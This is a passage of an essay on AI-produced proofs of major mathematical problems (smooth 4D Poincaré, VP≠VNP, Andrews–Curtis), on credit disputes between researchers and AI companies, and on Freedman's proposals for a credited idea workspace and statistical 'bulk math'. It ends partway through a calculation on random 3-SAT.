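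The second route comes from mathematical physics and involves counting the solutions to equations for objects called nonabelian monopoles, in a way that depends only on the smooth structure. According to *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's model also used this route to compute the Yamabe invariant of one exotic sphere. The Yamabe invariant is roughly the highest uniform curvature that a space of fixed size can have. It is 8√6π, or about 61.6, for the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, and the model got −8√2π, or about −35.5, for the exotic one.

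Lean has checked only the monopole route. OpenAI published the code without having run it, but by 5 December the website Is it solved? had compiled it in 74 minutes and found no gaps and no extra axioms. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) finds that the formal statement is the exact negation of the conjecture. The auditors found no hidden assumptions in the definitions they had read, though they had not yet read every intermediate definition behind the proof. So the conjecture is false whether or not the argument with lasagna modules is correct.

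That argument exists only in the paper. "So maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison wrote, and started a repository where anyone can send their AI to help write the Lean proof. If the argument fails, the people who built lasagna modules will be disappointed, but the conjecture would still be false. The Lean theorem also doesn't cover OpenAI's further claims, including the value of the Yamabe invariant and the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. GeekRadar, citing Nature, reports that specialists had begun to examine the papers.

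Another of the new papers bears on Freedman's own work. A two-dimensional sphere can be knotted in four-dimensional space, much as a loop of string can be knotted in three. Freedman's methods imply that such a sphere can be untangled topologically whenever a certain group attached to it is as simple as possible. OpenAI's paper describes a sphere that meets this condition but cannot be untangled smoothly, so here too the smooth version of the topological result is false.

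### P versus NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. One problem in NP is whether the points of a network, some joined by lines, can be coloured with three colours so that joined points always differ. A computer can check a colouring by looking at each line once. But a network of 100 points has 3¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and every known method needs an enormous search in the worst case. Computer scientists have proved that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, but most of them believe that it doesn't, which would mean that P ≠ NP.

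To prove this, one has to rule out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Two known barriers show why familiar arguments fail. The first, relativization, involves imagining that every computer has an extra instruction that answers some hard question in a single step. In 1975 three computer scientists found one such instruction that would make P and NP equal and another that would make them different. Many arguments work equally well whatever the extra instruction is, so they cannot settle whether P equals NP. The second, the natural proofs barrier, dates from the 1990s and concerns arguments that recognize hard functions by an easily tested property that most functions have. Anyone with such a property could use it to break codes that cryptographers believe to be secure, so these arguments can succeed only if the codes are weak.

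Nobody has proved or disproved P ≠ NP, but AI has changed the evidence. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This stronger claim held that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Its refutation means that hard problems are somewhat less hard than most experts assumed, though the time they need may still grow far faster than any fixed power of the number of unknowns. On 24 November, Aaronson raised his confidence to 96%.

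The reason was a proof of Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. It concerns arithmetic instead of general computation. For four numbers in a square, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a square with n rows, each is a sum of n! products, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products when n = 20. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut. Adding one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can turn most of the entries into zeros and finish in about n³ steps. The permanent has no minus signs, so this shortcut fails. Valiant conjectured that no recipe of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

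On 23 November Anthropic published a proof that the number of steps must be at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is some positive constant and log is again the natural logarithm. Later the same day OpenAI published a proof of the bound exp(c(log n)^(5/4)). A fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and both exponents eventually exceed k log n for every k, so both bounds eventually exceed every power of n, and Anthropic's does so sooner. If c were 1, Anthropic's bound would pass n³ only when n reached about 500 billion, and OpenAI's only at around 10³⁵. The best known recipe takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the true number of steps could be far higher than either bound. Both proofs come with Lean code.

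The two proofs seem to use similar techniques. Each first compresses a computation in a difficult way and then applies diagonalization, which builds a problem whose correct answer differs from each possible method's output on at least one input. Aaronson calls this "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization should get around the natural proofs barrier because it relies on one specially built function and needs no property that most functions share. Aaronson could not yet explain how the arguments avoid the arithmetic version of relativization.

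Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley founded to attack this kind of question. The programme's direct target was how large a determinant is needed to express the permanent, and an answer follows immediately from the new bounds. The proofs do not by themselves carry over to P versus NP, because an ordinary computer can inspect the individual digits of a number and branch on them, while Valiant's recipes can only add and multiply. Aaronson's one-point rise seems a fair measure of the result's bearing on the larger problem. Whether the technique will extend remains open, and he would not guess whether a proof was a day or a year away.

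### The Andrews–Curtis conjecture

The last problem is the least famous of the four. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A presentation describes a group by listing some basic operations, called generators, and some combinations of them that amount to doing nothing, called relators. For example, if the only generator is x and the only relator is xxx, then x behaves like a third of a full turn. If the relators force every generator to do nothing, the group is trivial. The most obvious presentation of the trivial group on two generators, x and y, has x and y themselves as its relators.

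James Andrews and Morton Curtis asked in 1965 whether one can always reach this obvious form from any other presentation of the trivial group with as many relators as generators. There are three kinds of move:

- replace a relator by its inverse, which undoes it
- multiply one relator by another
- put a generator or its inverse in front of a relator and the opposite behind it.

Three moves turn the relators xy and y into x and y. Inverting the second gives xy and y⁻¹. Multiplying the first by the second then gives xyy⁻¹, which is x, and inverting the second again restores y.

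The smallest unsettled case in a famous series by Selman Akbulut and Robion Kirby looks hardly more complicated. It has two generators and two relators, most easily written as the equations x³ = y⁴ and xyx = yxy. A short argument shows that the group is trivial. The second equation implies that putting xyx in front of a word and the inverse of xyx behind it swaps x and y in the word. Doing this to both sides of x³ = y⁴ gives y³ = x⁴. Then x = x⁴x⁻³ = y³y⁻⁴ = y⁻¹. Substituting this into xyx = yxy gives x = y, so x³ = x⁴, and x and y are both the identity.

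But nobody has turned this argument into a sequence of allowed moves. The argument uses x³ = y⁴ twice, once as it stands and once with x and y swapped. The moves do not allow a spare copy, since each one overwrites a relator and there are never more than two. A successful path may have to make the relators much longer before they become short again, so a search that always prefers shorter relators gets stuck. Sergei Gukov of Caltech told Scientific American that a single path might have millions or even billions of steps. His group chose the problem because progress would force them to build AI systems that can cope with such lengths.

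In that work, Gruen, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained programs by rewarding them for success, and studied what to do when successes are rare but very valuable. They also showed how to shorten all but two of the presentations in the Akbulut–Kirby series. Other researchers have settled single cases. *Automated theorem proving reveals a lengthy Andrews–Curtis trivialization* (2025) gives a long sequence of moves for a presentation with the relators a⁻¹b⁹ab⁻¹⁰ and a⁻¹b⁻¹aba⁻¹. When the automated prover found the sequence, nobody had known whether one existed, but others had settled the case by different methods by the time the paper was published.

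Results like these can't prove the conjecture, because there are infinitely many presentations. They can't disprove it either, because a failed search shows only that any path must be longer than those searched. Disproving it would require an invariant, a quantity that none of the moves can change and that differs between some presentation and the obvious one. The work on exotic spheres succeeded by finding invariants of this kind for smooth spaces.

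The two problems are related. A presentation of the trivial group with equally many generators and relators describes how to build a five-dimensional space whose boundary is topologically a four-dimensional sphere. The allowed moves do not change the boundary's smooth structure, so if they lead to the obvious presentation, the boundary is the ordinary sphere. An exotic sphere built this way would therefore disprove Andrews–Curtis. OpenAI's exotic spheres would do so only if one of them can be built this way, and none of the six papers is about whether one can.

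Caltech's *Anima Anandkumar and Sergei Gukov Receive AIMath DARPA Grant* calls the conjecture unsolved and says the two researchers have stated it in Lean and used language models to look for theorems about it. No proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since Freedman's essay. This may be due as much to limited effort by the AI companies as to the problem's difficulty, since Andrews–Curtis carries no million-dollar prize and few people outside topology and group theory have heard of it.

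### Thinking around a solved problem

Freedman wants people to think "about, or at least around" the most intractable problems. Three weeks later, the main question in two of his four examples has been settled, so anyone who wants to be the first to answer something there has to work on the questions around it.

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, had already argued that this leaves plenty to do. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026), he considers the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures that connects number theory with symmetry. The October release had barely touched the program's general problems. But even if AI had solved all of them, he writes, thinking that this "solved number theory" would be as naive as thinking that the periodic table solved chemistry.

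The new results on spheres partly support him. Topologists now know that exotic four-dimensional spheres exist but have no list of them. They still don't know whether every smooth three-dimensional sphere inside the ordinary four-dimensional one has an ordinary ball on each side, which is the smooth Schoenflies problem. OpenAI's papers describe an exotic ball, but it does not fit smoothly inside the ordinary sphere, so it does not help answer this question. Aaronson expects that people will need years to explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and rebuild it for themselves.

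The comparison with chemistry is weaker in another respect, because chemists still had to do the work that followed from the periodic table, while OpenAI's six papers include follow-up work. The lasagna argument against the conjecture needs only two of them. The other four address related questions, and one contains an argument that no finite set of exotic spheres yields all the others by joining them together. Topologists would once have spent years on such questions after a disproof, but this time proposed answers came out the same day.

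Work around a problem has a better record when it comes before the solution. Freedman's 2009 paper failed to disprove the conjecture, but it documented an attempt on a special case, as he recommends, and two of its authors later helped build the tool used in OpenAI's main paper. If that paper's argument is correct, it is a very good example of human ideas contributing to an AI solution. However, the solution came 17 years after the 2009 paper, and the theorem that Lean has checked does not use lasagna modules. Geometric Complexity Theory is a less encouraging example. Mathematicians spent many years developing it, but the AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP took a shorter route. Anyone who joined the programme to prove Valiant's conjecture has lost that goal, though the theory may still be useful for other questions.

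For the two remaining problems, a person can at least choose work that would still be useful if the problem were suddenly solved. On Andrews–Curtis, searching for sequences of moves one presentation at a time gives results that are easy to document, but machines are already good at such searches. An invariant would be much harder to find, but it would still help classify presentations if someone else disproved the conjecture first. P versus NP offers fewer modest targets of this sort, and the large companies are no longer the only competitors. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Pace Nielsen points to a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof.

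## A shared workspace that records and credits ideas

Freedman's argument for a new kind of record starts from Adi Shamir's reason for giving up P versus NP, which was that no test could distinguish the work from "doing nothing at all". Someone who spends three years on the problem and discards forty approaches may learn a great deal but, unlike someone who proves a small theorem, have no paper to show for it. A hiring committee cannot tell those years from idle ones, and eventually the person may doubt the difference too. Freedman therefore wants work on the hardest problems to be "documentable", for people's sanity as well as their careers.

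Journals rarely publish approaches that have not yet produced results. The shared workspace would record ideas as soon as people type them and evaluate them by what others do with them. AI systems can already circulate ideas. Crediting the right person is much harder, and mathematicians and biologists quarrelled with AI companies over credit in the autumn of 2026.

### From a typed idea to a tenure file

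Mathematicians who join the workspace agree that AI companies may train their models on everything they type. The same inputs go into a library of "human contributed research ideas", which other members can draw on in real time through their own conversations with the models. When an idea proves fruitful, the models pass it on to people who could use it, with an acknowledgement, and track how useful it has been worldwide. The contributor or a department chair can ask for this record, which is turned into a score if necessary to support a tenure decision, a job application or a grant proposal.

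Suppose nobody had yet thought of using colours to show that tiles cannot cover a shape. Ana, a mathematician, wants to know whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. She types into the workspace that a domino always covers one black square and one white one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover it. The library stores the idea with her name and the date.

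A week later Ben, who has never heard of Ana, asks a model about a cube made of 64 small cubes, four along each edge. Two small cubes are missing, at opposite corners of one face, and he wants to fill the rest with bricks two small cubes long. The model finds Ana's entry, suggests colouring the small cubes alternately, and credits her with the idea. Again 30 of one colour and 32 of the other remain, so the bricks cannot fill the space, and Ben has a theorem. Ana's record now shows one idea, one use and one theorem. But she has lost the chance to extend her trick to three dimensions herself, which is what Freedman means when he writes that "we accept being scooped".

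Freedman expects the models to speed up communication by a factor of ten, as the internet did when it replaced letters. A similar way of sharing ideas has already worked among AI agents. Awan (2026) describes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* how OpenAI divided its Navier–Stokes agents into groups that tried different approaches. Codex, the company's coding tool, collected promising intermediate results from the groups, and OpenAI fed them into later prompts. The agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the experiment began. Unlike mathematicians, the agents didn't need credit to get jobs, so OpenAI could share their ideas without tracking where each one came from.

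### Tracing an idea to its source

Ana got her acknowledgement because the model found her entry in the library. The library can log each look-up, so an auditor could later confirm that her entry had reached Ben's conversation. The log would be good evidence of where the suggestion came from, though it would not prove that Ben needed her entry.

Training leaves no such trail. When a company trains a model on Ana's conversation, the text slightly changes a huge number of numerical settings, none of which is labelled as hers. The model might then suggest colouring to Ben without looking anything up, and he could not rely on it to identify the source. Researchers can estimate which training texts influenced an answer most, but the estimates are rough, and they are harder to interpret when many texts contain versions of the same idea.

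Training on everything people type therefore makes it harder to credit them. Delaying the training would solve much of this problem. If companies waited, say, two years before training on an entry, the models could use it until then only by looking it up, and each look-up would leave a record.

In two disputes of September 2026, scientists had put unpublished work into a company's AI tool before the company announced a similar result. In the first, over Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used Claude and Codex to study the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, and had shown that these fluids can blow up under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also relies on such a force. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of the new model's training to 28 August, when human work on these questions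 was already well advanced.

According to Awan, Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, so he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI first told him that the model did not "look up" user data, which left open whether it had trained on his sessions. After an investigation, the company concluded that nothing he had typed into Codex over the previous two months had influenced the system, through training or otherwise. It added that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work. Buckmaster had been careful not to accuse anyone: "I do not know what their model did, or how."

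No evidence contradicts OpenAI's statement, but the two men's work did influence the company in another way. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, which was one reason it tried its model on all the remaining ones. It later realized that the rumours were connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It then decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of its own result on the Euler equations. Hearing that a hard problem may be within reach is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it, but a library of research ideas would not record a rumour as anyone's contribution.

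The second dispute came from biology. On 23 September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system's long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats resembles part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

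Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had spent four years on this enzyme system. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a Turkish report on the case, says he suspected that the discovery had drawn on findings his team had shared with Claude. CNN covered the dispute in October. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre told CNN he had kept drafts of his dissertation in a private Claude account and that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not prove that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved much more human direction and earlier knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

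Anthropic's reply appeared in a New York Times story that also ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The company said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. If so, the resemblance is a coincidence or comes from published work that both sides knew. Outsiders cannot check this, because Mestre's drafts are unpublished and only Anthropic can inspect its training data and access records.

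Freedman's workspace would have helped both men by publicly recording what each had found and when. But anyone, including the companies, could have used those findings as soon as they were posted. The companies also could no longer have answered a complaint by pointing out that they don't train on users' conversations, because every member of the workspace would have agreed to let them.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) offers a simpler rule for credit, which avoids the question of what a model learned from whom. Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and with the company's agreement they set up an independent group instead. The members are unpaid, and Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have accepted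 no limits on what they can say in public apart from confidentiality.

The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release their results, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026). It recommends that companies search the literature for ideas related to those in their proofs and cite the papers that first introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Mathematicians already follow this practice. Readers can then check who published an idea first by comparing dates, without having to determine whether the model learned it in training, which is impossible to establish.

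The citation rule works well for published ideas that have a name. Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had described their lasagna modules in a 2022 paper, and when OpenAI's December paper on exotic spheres used the modules, Morrison recognized the programme at once. The rule could not protect Mestre's dissertation drafts, because nobody else had read them.

The workspace could extend the rule by crediting whoever made the earliest entry containing an idea. But the date of an entry shows only who typed the idea first. If Ben had heard Ana's trick in a seminar and entered it before she did, the workspace would credit him. It would need a way to correct such entries, and people willing to hear the complaints.

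It would also have to decide when two ideas are the same. Suppose Carla wants to remove one square from a chessboard so that 21 straight tiles, each three squares long, cover the rest. She colours the board in diagonal stripes of three colours, so that every tile covers one square of each. One colour occurs on 22 squares and the other two on 21 each, so the missing square must have the colour that occurs 22 times. The principle is Ana's, but choosing the stripes took some thought. In a paper, Carla could cite Ana and explain her own addition, but a score would require a number for Ana's share.

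Current models are not very good at acknowledgements, as Dana Moshkovitz's texts to Aaronson about the Unique Games paper showed. AGMAI concedes that language models may not yet match mathematicians in attribution, but still expects the companies to do their best. Readers can't easily fill the gaps later because, as *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) points out, they generally can't tell from a finished work how it came about.

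### Turning usefulness into a score

Scoring ideas by how often the models pass them on would be easiest, but it would favour general advice over good ideas. The advice to "look for a quantity that the moves cannot change" applies to many problems and would come up every day, while an idea that solves one famous problem might come up once. An entry this broad could even receive part of the credit for the disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture, since that proof depends on finding such a quantity.

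A better measure would be how much an idea raises the chance of a proof, because a count of look-ups can't show whether the idea made a difference. Nobody can measure this for human mathematicians, since a person who has heard an idea can't try the problem again without it, but it can be measured with a model. Suppose 100 copies of a model get Ben's problem with Ana's entry, and another 100 get it without the entry. If 60 copies in the first group succeed and 20 in the second, the entry adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a proof.

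But the experiment works only if the model has not learned the idea in training. A model trained on Ana's entry could use colouring in both halves of the experiment, so her idea would seem to add nothing. This is another reason to delay training on new entries, or at least to keep an older version of the model for such tests.

Most proofs need several ideas, which makes credit harder to divide. Suppose a proof needs both Ana's idea and Ben's. Removing either destroys the proof, so each seems to deserve all the credit, and the total comes to 200%. If either idea would have been enough alone, removing one changes nothing, so both seem to deserve none. In the 1950s, the economist Lloyd Shapley found a way to avoid both problems. His method adds the ideas one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each idea the average of what it contributes when it is added. In both examples, Ana and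 Ben get half each.

This method is fair but expensive. Ten ideas have 1,024 possible combinations, so testing each one 100 times takes more than 100,000 runs. At $100 per run, the low end of the rough estimate for an average result in the October release, dividing the credit for one theorem would cost over $10 million. Ana's simple comparison would cost about $20,000 at the same price per run. A university might pay $20,000 before a disputed tenure decision, but it probably wouldn't pay that for every idea in a library.

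Whatever the formula, people would try to raise their scores once jobs depended on them. Ana could split her trick into five entries or have friends ask the models questions that lead to it. She could also have an AI write thousands of plausible entries in her name, hoping that some prove useful. The economist Charles Goodhart warned that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them for control, and citation counts have had this problem for decades. The workspace would have another problem, because the models that select whose ideas to pass on would also produce the scores. An early entry that they recommended often would be used more, which might lead them to recommend it even more.

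The score would also come too late for the people Freedman most wants to help. The paper on lasagna modules took about four years to be used in OpenAI's proof. His own 2009 paper took 17 years to contribute to a solution, and did so through its authors' later work. American universities usually decide on tenure after about six years. By then, a young mathematician with an excellent idea about P versus NP might still have a score of zero, and the tenure committee would be no better informed than Shamir was.

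To make up for this, the workspace could also count failed ideas that save other people time. The barriers to proving P ≠ NP are famous examples that anyone starting on the problem now has to know. Recording a less famous failure and explaining what went wrong could save the next person a few months. Counting these ideas would come closer to answering Shamir than counting successful uses, although a model would have to detect each time such a record helped someone avoid a mistake.

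A few people want to give machines a larger role than Freedman does. In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, Runge (2026) imagines a "Mathematical Universal Machine" that would measure the progress of mathematics, while publications would mainly help people understand it. Measuring a subject's progress is less dangerous than scoring its practitioners, because nobody loses a job over a misjudged theorem. Freedman's score has to divide credit fairly between individuals, which causes the difficulties described above.

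Credit also has to be divided between people and models. The Clay Mathematics Institute faces this problem with its prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the YouTube channel Numberphile that the institute had not yet decided who should get the credit for the proof, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), a Chinese news report. Alpöge, who announced the proof, has described his own part as steering Claude towards the right framework and has praised how Claude then finished the argument. He has not said whether he wants the prize. OpenAI said in September that it would not claim the Navier–Stokes prize.

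Anthropic could test how much Alpöge's steering mattered by running Claude again without it. The Clay Mathematics Institute has instead chosen to wait, and Bridson said that it would not award the prize until mathematicians had extracted enough understanding from the proof. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), a statement of 4 December, defends the "unhurried nature" of its procedure, whose rules cover both correctness and credit. The only Millennium prize so far went to Grigori Perelman in 2010, about eight years after he put forward his proof, and he declined it.

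The institute has a board, expert advisers and only a handful of problems, yet it needs years for each. Freedman wants models to make similar judgements about everybody's ideas within weeks. The models would have to judge much less carefully, which is acceptable for a friendly note that Ana's trick has helped someone, but not for deciding who gets tenure.

### Who pays for being scooped

Bridson also remarked that mathematicians generally care less about money than about the beauty of the subject and fair recognition for their work. Events surrounding the Unique Games Conjecture show how far they will go to protect that recognition. Quanta Magazine reports that on the morning of 11 September, a friend texted Dor Minzer of MIT to ask whether he was close to settling the conjecture. Minzer thought it was a joke. Further messages made it clear that people believed OpenAI had a proof and might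 publish it any day.

Minzer had worked on related questions for seven years. A few months earlier, he and two doctoral students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had proved the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, but they were still writing the paper. Each constraint in a 4-to-1 game links two unknowns. The first determines the second, but the second leaves four possibilities for the first, whereas in a unique game each determines the other. Using a new error-correcting code, the three showed that approximate solutions to 4-to-1 games are still hard to find. Their result also implies that even if a network can be coloured with three colours, finding a valid colouring with any fixed larger number of colours is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP).

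They posted a 95-page manuscript on 14 September, three days after the first message. According to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they wrote in a note on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the paper was not in the state they would have liked for publication. OpenAI's release of 6 October contained the Unique Games Conjecture and a result on 2-to-1 games that was stronger than theirs. If they had spent the usual months polishing the paper, few people would have believed that they had proved their theorem first.

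In Freedman's workspace, a dated entry from the summer would have proved that the result was theirs, and they could have finished the paper in peace. But everyone else could have used their new code from the day they described it. A company that put its agents to work on the entry might have had the stronger theorem before the end of the week. Minzer, an established professor, could have accepted that more easily than his students, who still have to find jobs.

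Freedman, who has a Fields Medal, risks little by giving his ideas away. People will believe the ideas were his, and he doesn't need them to get hired. For beginners, a first good idea may be the only evidence of their ability to have good ideas. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) records such worries from young mathematicians. One asks how hiring committees will "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers". Another worries whether mathematics will remain a meritocracy.

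Consent would also become less voluntary over time. Freedman leaves people free to keep their distance from AI, but once some applicants can show a committee their scores, an applicant without one may seem to be hiding something. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Freedman's own centre in October, recommends maintaining ways of contributing to mathematics that do not depend on AI tools.

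To protect young people in another way, the same report recommends that the profession stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, especially when AI could produce the argument with little work. It also recommends that departments give credit for independent proofs and meaningful partial progress, even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. Fei and Wang would then lose little from OpenAI proving a stronger result. This seems a better remedy than a score, which would only record the harm of being scooped. But committees would have to change their habits, and they may not do so before current students apply for jobs.

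The report also suggests that during the transition departments might accept research statements that don't mention future plans. Applicants could then keep their best unfinished ideas to themselves, which is the opposite of what Freedman asks.

Cryptography offers a compromise. A hash is a short string computed from a text. Changing a single letter of the text changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash. If Minzer's group had published a hash of their manuscript in the summer, they could have revealed the manuscript later and proved that it existed by that date. Galileo did something similar when he announced discoveries as anagrams. A workspace could let members seal an entry for six months and then open it automatically. This would slow the exchange of ideas a little, but students would have time to finish their papers, and more of them might join.

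### Who keeps the library

Freedman imagines the frontier models sharing one workspace, so the companies behind them would have to cooperate. In practice, the companies compete on the same problems, sometimes with proofs on the same day. A company that ran the workspace alone would see every new idea first, and members would have to trust it not to test those ideas on an internal model that nobody outside the company can use.

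AGMAI's recommendations would rule this out for finished results. Companies should deposit their papers in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls. Each paper should have a permanent, citable identifier, and the repository should record later changes and preferably allow comments. *Hostages* (2026), an essay on the future of the profession, proposes storing results in more than one place if possible. These measures would also suit a library of ideas. For Freedman's purposes, the most useful addition would be a public log of who, including the companies' own agents, has looked up which entry.

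AGMAI also wants each company to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. It asks companies to explain how they chose their problems, how AI came to be used on each, and how many comparable problems the models failed to solve. Buckmaster had to ask OpenAI privately for some of this information about Navier–Stokes. The group also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Freedman does not ask for this. The exchange is rather one-sided if people give their ideas to companies that keep their best models to themselves.

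OpenAI followed some of this advice a week later. It put the October manuscripts in a GitHub repository, with rules for revising and citing them, and published statistics on how many problems it had tried. It also promised better citations in future releases and funding for workshops on major AI results. But the repository belongs to the company, which was still looking for a community-run alternative that met the group's guidelines. The repository's citation rules help people credit OpenAI's papers, but they don't help a mathematician whose unpublished suggestion helped a model, which is the case Freedman cares about.

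The closest thing to a working version of Freedman's idea is Morrison's public repository for turning the lasagna argument into Lean code, though it is much smaller. A blueprint there breaks the long proof into smaller statements and shows how they fit together, so that people and their AIs can each pick one to work on. Experts can also improve the blueprint, and Morrison has promised to accept any changes they make.

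A repository of this kind avoids several problems that a general library of ideas would have. Everyone can see who made each change and when. Lean checks the proofs, so a contribution counts because it works, regardless of how a model would rate it. The code also shows which other parts of the proof depend on a statement, which gives a rough idea of the statement's usefulness without any formula. The record does not show how much of a contribution came from a person and how much from their AI. The repository also works only because the goal is already clear. Nobody could write a blueprint for P versus NP today, so someone with a vague but promising thought about it would have nowhere to put it.

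Mathematicians could still start with a library limited to one problem or one field. It would be easier to check than a worldwide one, and its members would often know each other well enough to notice a false claim. They could write short entries about approaches that failed as well as ones that worked. Universities or learned societies could run the library, and the companies could connect their models to it on equal terms. It would need much less from the companies than Freedman's does, and the mathematicians could leave if they didn't like how the companies behaved.

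### Judging people by how they explain their work

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT would put less weight on records of every kind. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they argue that mathematics should move away from an "ownership culture" in which careers depend on priority and lists of publications. AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, so a paper no longer proves much about the person whose name is on it. They propose that hiring rely more on sustained contact with the candidate through talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and joint work. Papers would still count, but would not be decisive on their own.

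An examiner could learn a lot about Ana this way. Her trick shows that a covering is impossible when the two colours don't balance, and the examiner might ask whether a covering always exists when they do. It doesn't if, for example, four squares are missing, two of each colour, and two of them were the only neighbours of a corner that is still there. The colours balance, but no domino can cover the corner. If Ana understands her idea, she can probably find this example within a few minutes at the board. Someone who had copied the entry from a model might not, though the library's record would look the same for both.

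*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, reaches a similar view. To be hired, a mathematician would need to have contributed to human understanding and be excellent at communicating mathematics. Explaining AI's results could count towards this if the person plays a critical part in the translation. The dialogue jokingly calls this the "Hiring Value Theorem" and admits that only future hiring seasons can confirm or refute it. Similarly, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Gowers would give more credit to those who explain machine results and fit them into the rest of mathematics than to those who generate them.

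Talks and oral examinations favour confident speakers and may lead a committee to prefer people who resemble its members. They also take a lot of time. If a department gave each of 300 applicants an hour with three professors, the interviews would take 900 hours of the professors' time. In practice, it would still need written records, such as papers, letters or perhaps a score like Freedman's, to shorten the list first. But a wrong score does less damage if it only helps to decide whom to interview than if it decides who gets the job.

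An interview would also suit the kind of work Shamir gave up. Someone who has spent three years on P versus NP without a result can still explain forty approaches, where each one failed, and which failures were surprising. An expert would need about an hour to tell this person from someone who had done nothing.

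## Studying many mathematical statements at once

Freedman expects AI to change what mathematicians study as well as how they share it. Mathematicians normally prove one statement at a time. In "bulk math", they would take a large family of similar statements and find what share of them is true or provable, and how that share varies across the family. He imagines a new field, "the statistical physics of truth (or provability)". Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule, and mathematicians in the new field would similarly describe mathematical statements in aggregate. His existing example is k-SAT, a family of logic problems. He expects AI to extend the approach first to Diophantine equations (polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers or fractions) and later to knots and three-dimensional spaces.

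Freedman has been interested in this since at least 2020, when he gave a talk in Auckland called *Some Thoughts on Physics*. He asked whether path integrals, which physicists use to add up every possible history of a system, could give a statement a truth value "based on preponderance of evidence". *The Physicalization of Metamathematics and Its Implications for the Foundations of Mathematics*, from the Wolfram Institute, also considers what mathematics is like "in bulk".

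### The threshold for random 3-SAT

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that are each true or false. Each clause contains three variables and specifies a value for each, and it holds if at least one variable has its specified value. For example, "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true" fails only when x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false, which is one of eight possible combinations. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all its clauses hold. In k-SAT, each clause contains k variables.

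To make a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and αn clauses, one picks three different variables at random for each clause and tosses a coin to decide whether to negate each one. The clauses rarely conflict when α is small and almost certainly conflict when it is large.

A short calculation gives a first estimate of where this changes. Any particular choice of values makes a random clause hold with probability 7/8. The clauses are independent, so it makes all of them hold with probability (7/8)^(αn). There are 2ⁿ possible choices, so the expected number of solutions is

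2ⁿ(7/8)^(αn) = [2(7/8)^α]ⁿ.

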